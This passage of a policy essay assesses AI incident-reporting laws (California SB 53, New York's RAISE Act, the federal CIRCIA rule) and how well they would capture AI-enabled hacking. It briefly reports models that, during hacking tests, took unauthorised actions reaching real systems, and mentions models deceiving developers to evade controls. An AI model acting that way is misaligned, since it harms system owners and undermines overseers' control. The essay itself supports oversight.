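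The best defence of the Five Eyes statement is that its advice would be sensible even if its forecast about AI turned out to be wrong. The agencies told executives to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse their response to a breach, and they acknowledged that none of this advice was new. But the three-page statement would be a poor basis for restricting a model or for telling the public how fast AI-enabled attacks are growing.

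### Laws that require incident reports

Better incident reporting could reduce guesswork in later assessments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Starting 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

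A shorter reporting deadline helps officials warn other potential victims, but it would have added little to the record of 2026, because in both the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's January incident, most of the delay came before the company knew what its models had done.

California's definition is also narrow. It mainly covers deaths and injuries, catastrophes that seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The Hugging Face intrusion may well fall outside it, as would most criminal attacks that use AI. The state keeps individual reports confidential, although from 2027 its emergency office must produce a yearly summary. These laws should therefore produce more information about rare, severe failures than about how common AI-assisted hacking is.

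The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could improve measurement more because it places reporting duties on victims. It would cover attacks that used an open-weight model no AI company could monitor. Organisations in critical sectors will have to report substantial incidents to CISA, the American cyber security agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a draft in 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026.

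CISA estimated that its draft rule would apply to more than 316,000 organisations. That would provide the denominator for a base rate, which most counts of attacks lack. The law also requires CISA to publish aggregated findings every quarter, often enough to reveal a rise like the one in autumn 2026. But Congress passed the law before ChatGPT came out, and its list of required report contents has no separate item for AI. Unless CISA adds a question about signs of AI use and the evidence for them, the reports will show whether attacks are increasing but not whether a growing share of them involve AI.

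A proposed federal bill on AI incidents would exempt structured testing. Some exemption makes sense because hacking tests are meant to produce successful attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy, for example, were not incidents. But the exemption should end when a model reaches a real system outside the test. The Hugging Face intrusion and all four of Anthropic's serious incidents began as tests, so a broader exemption would leave the best-documented unauthorised model actions out of the official record.
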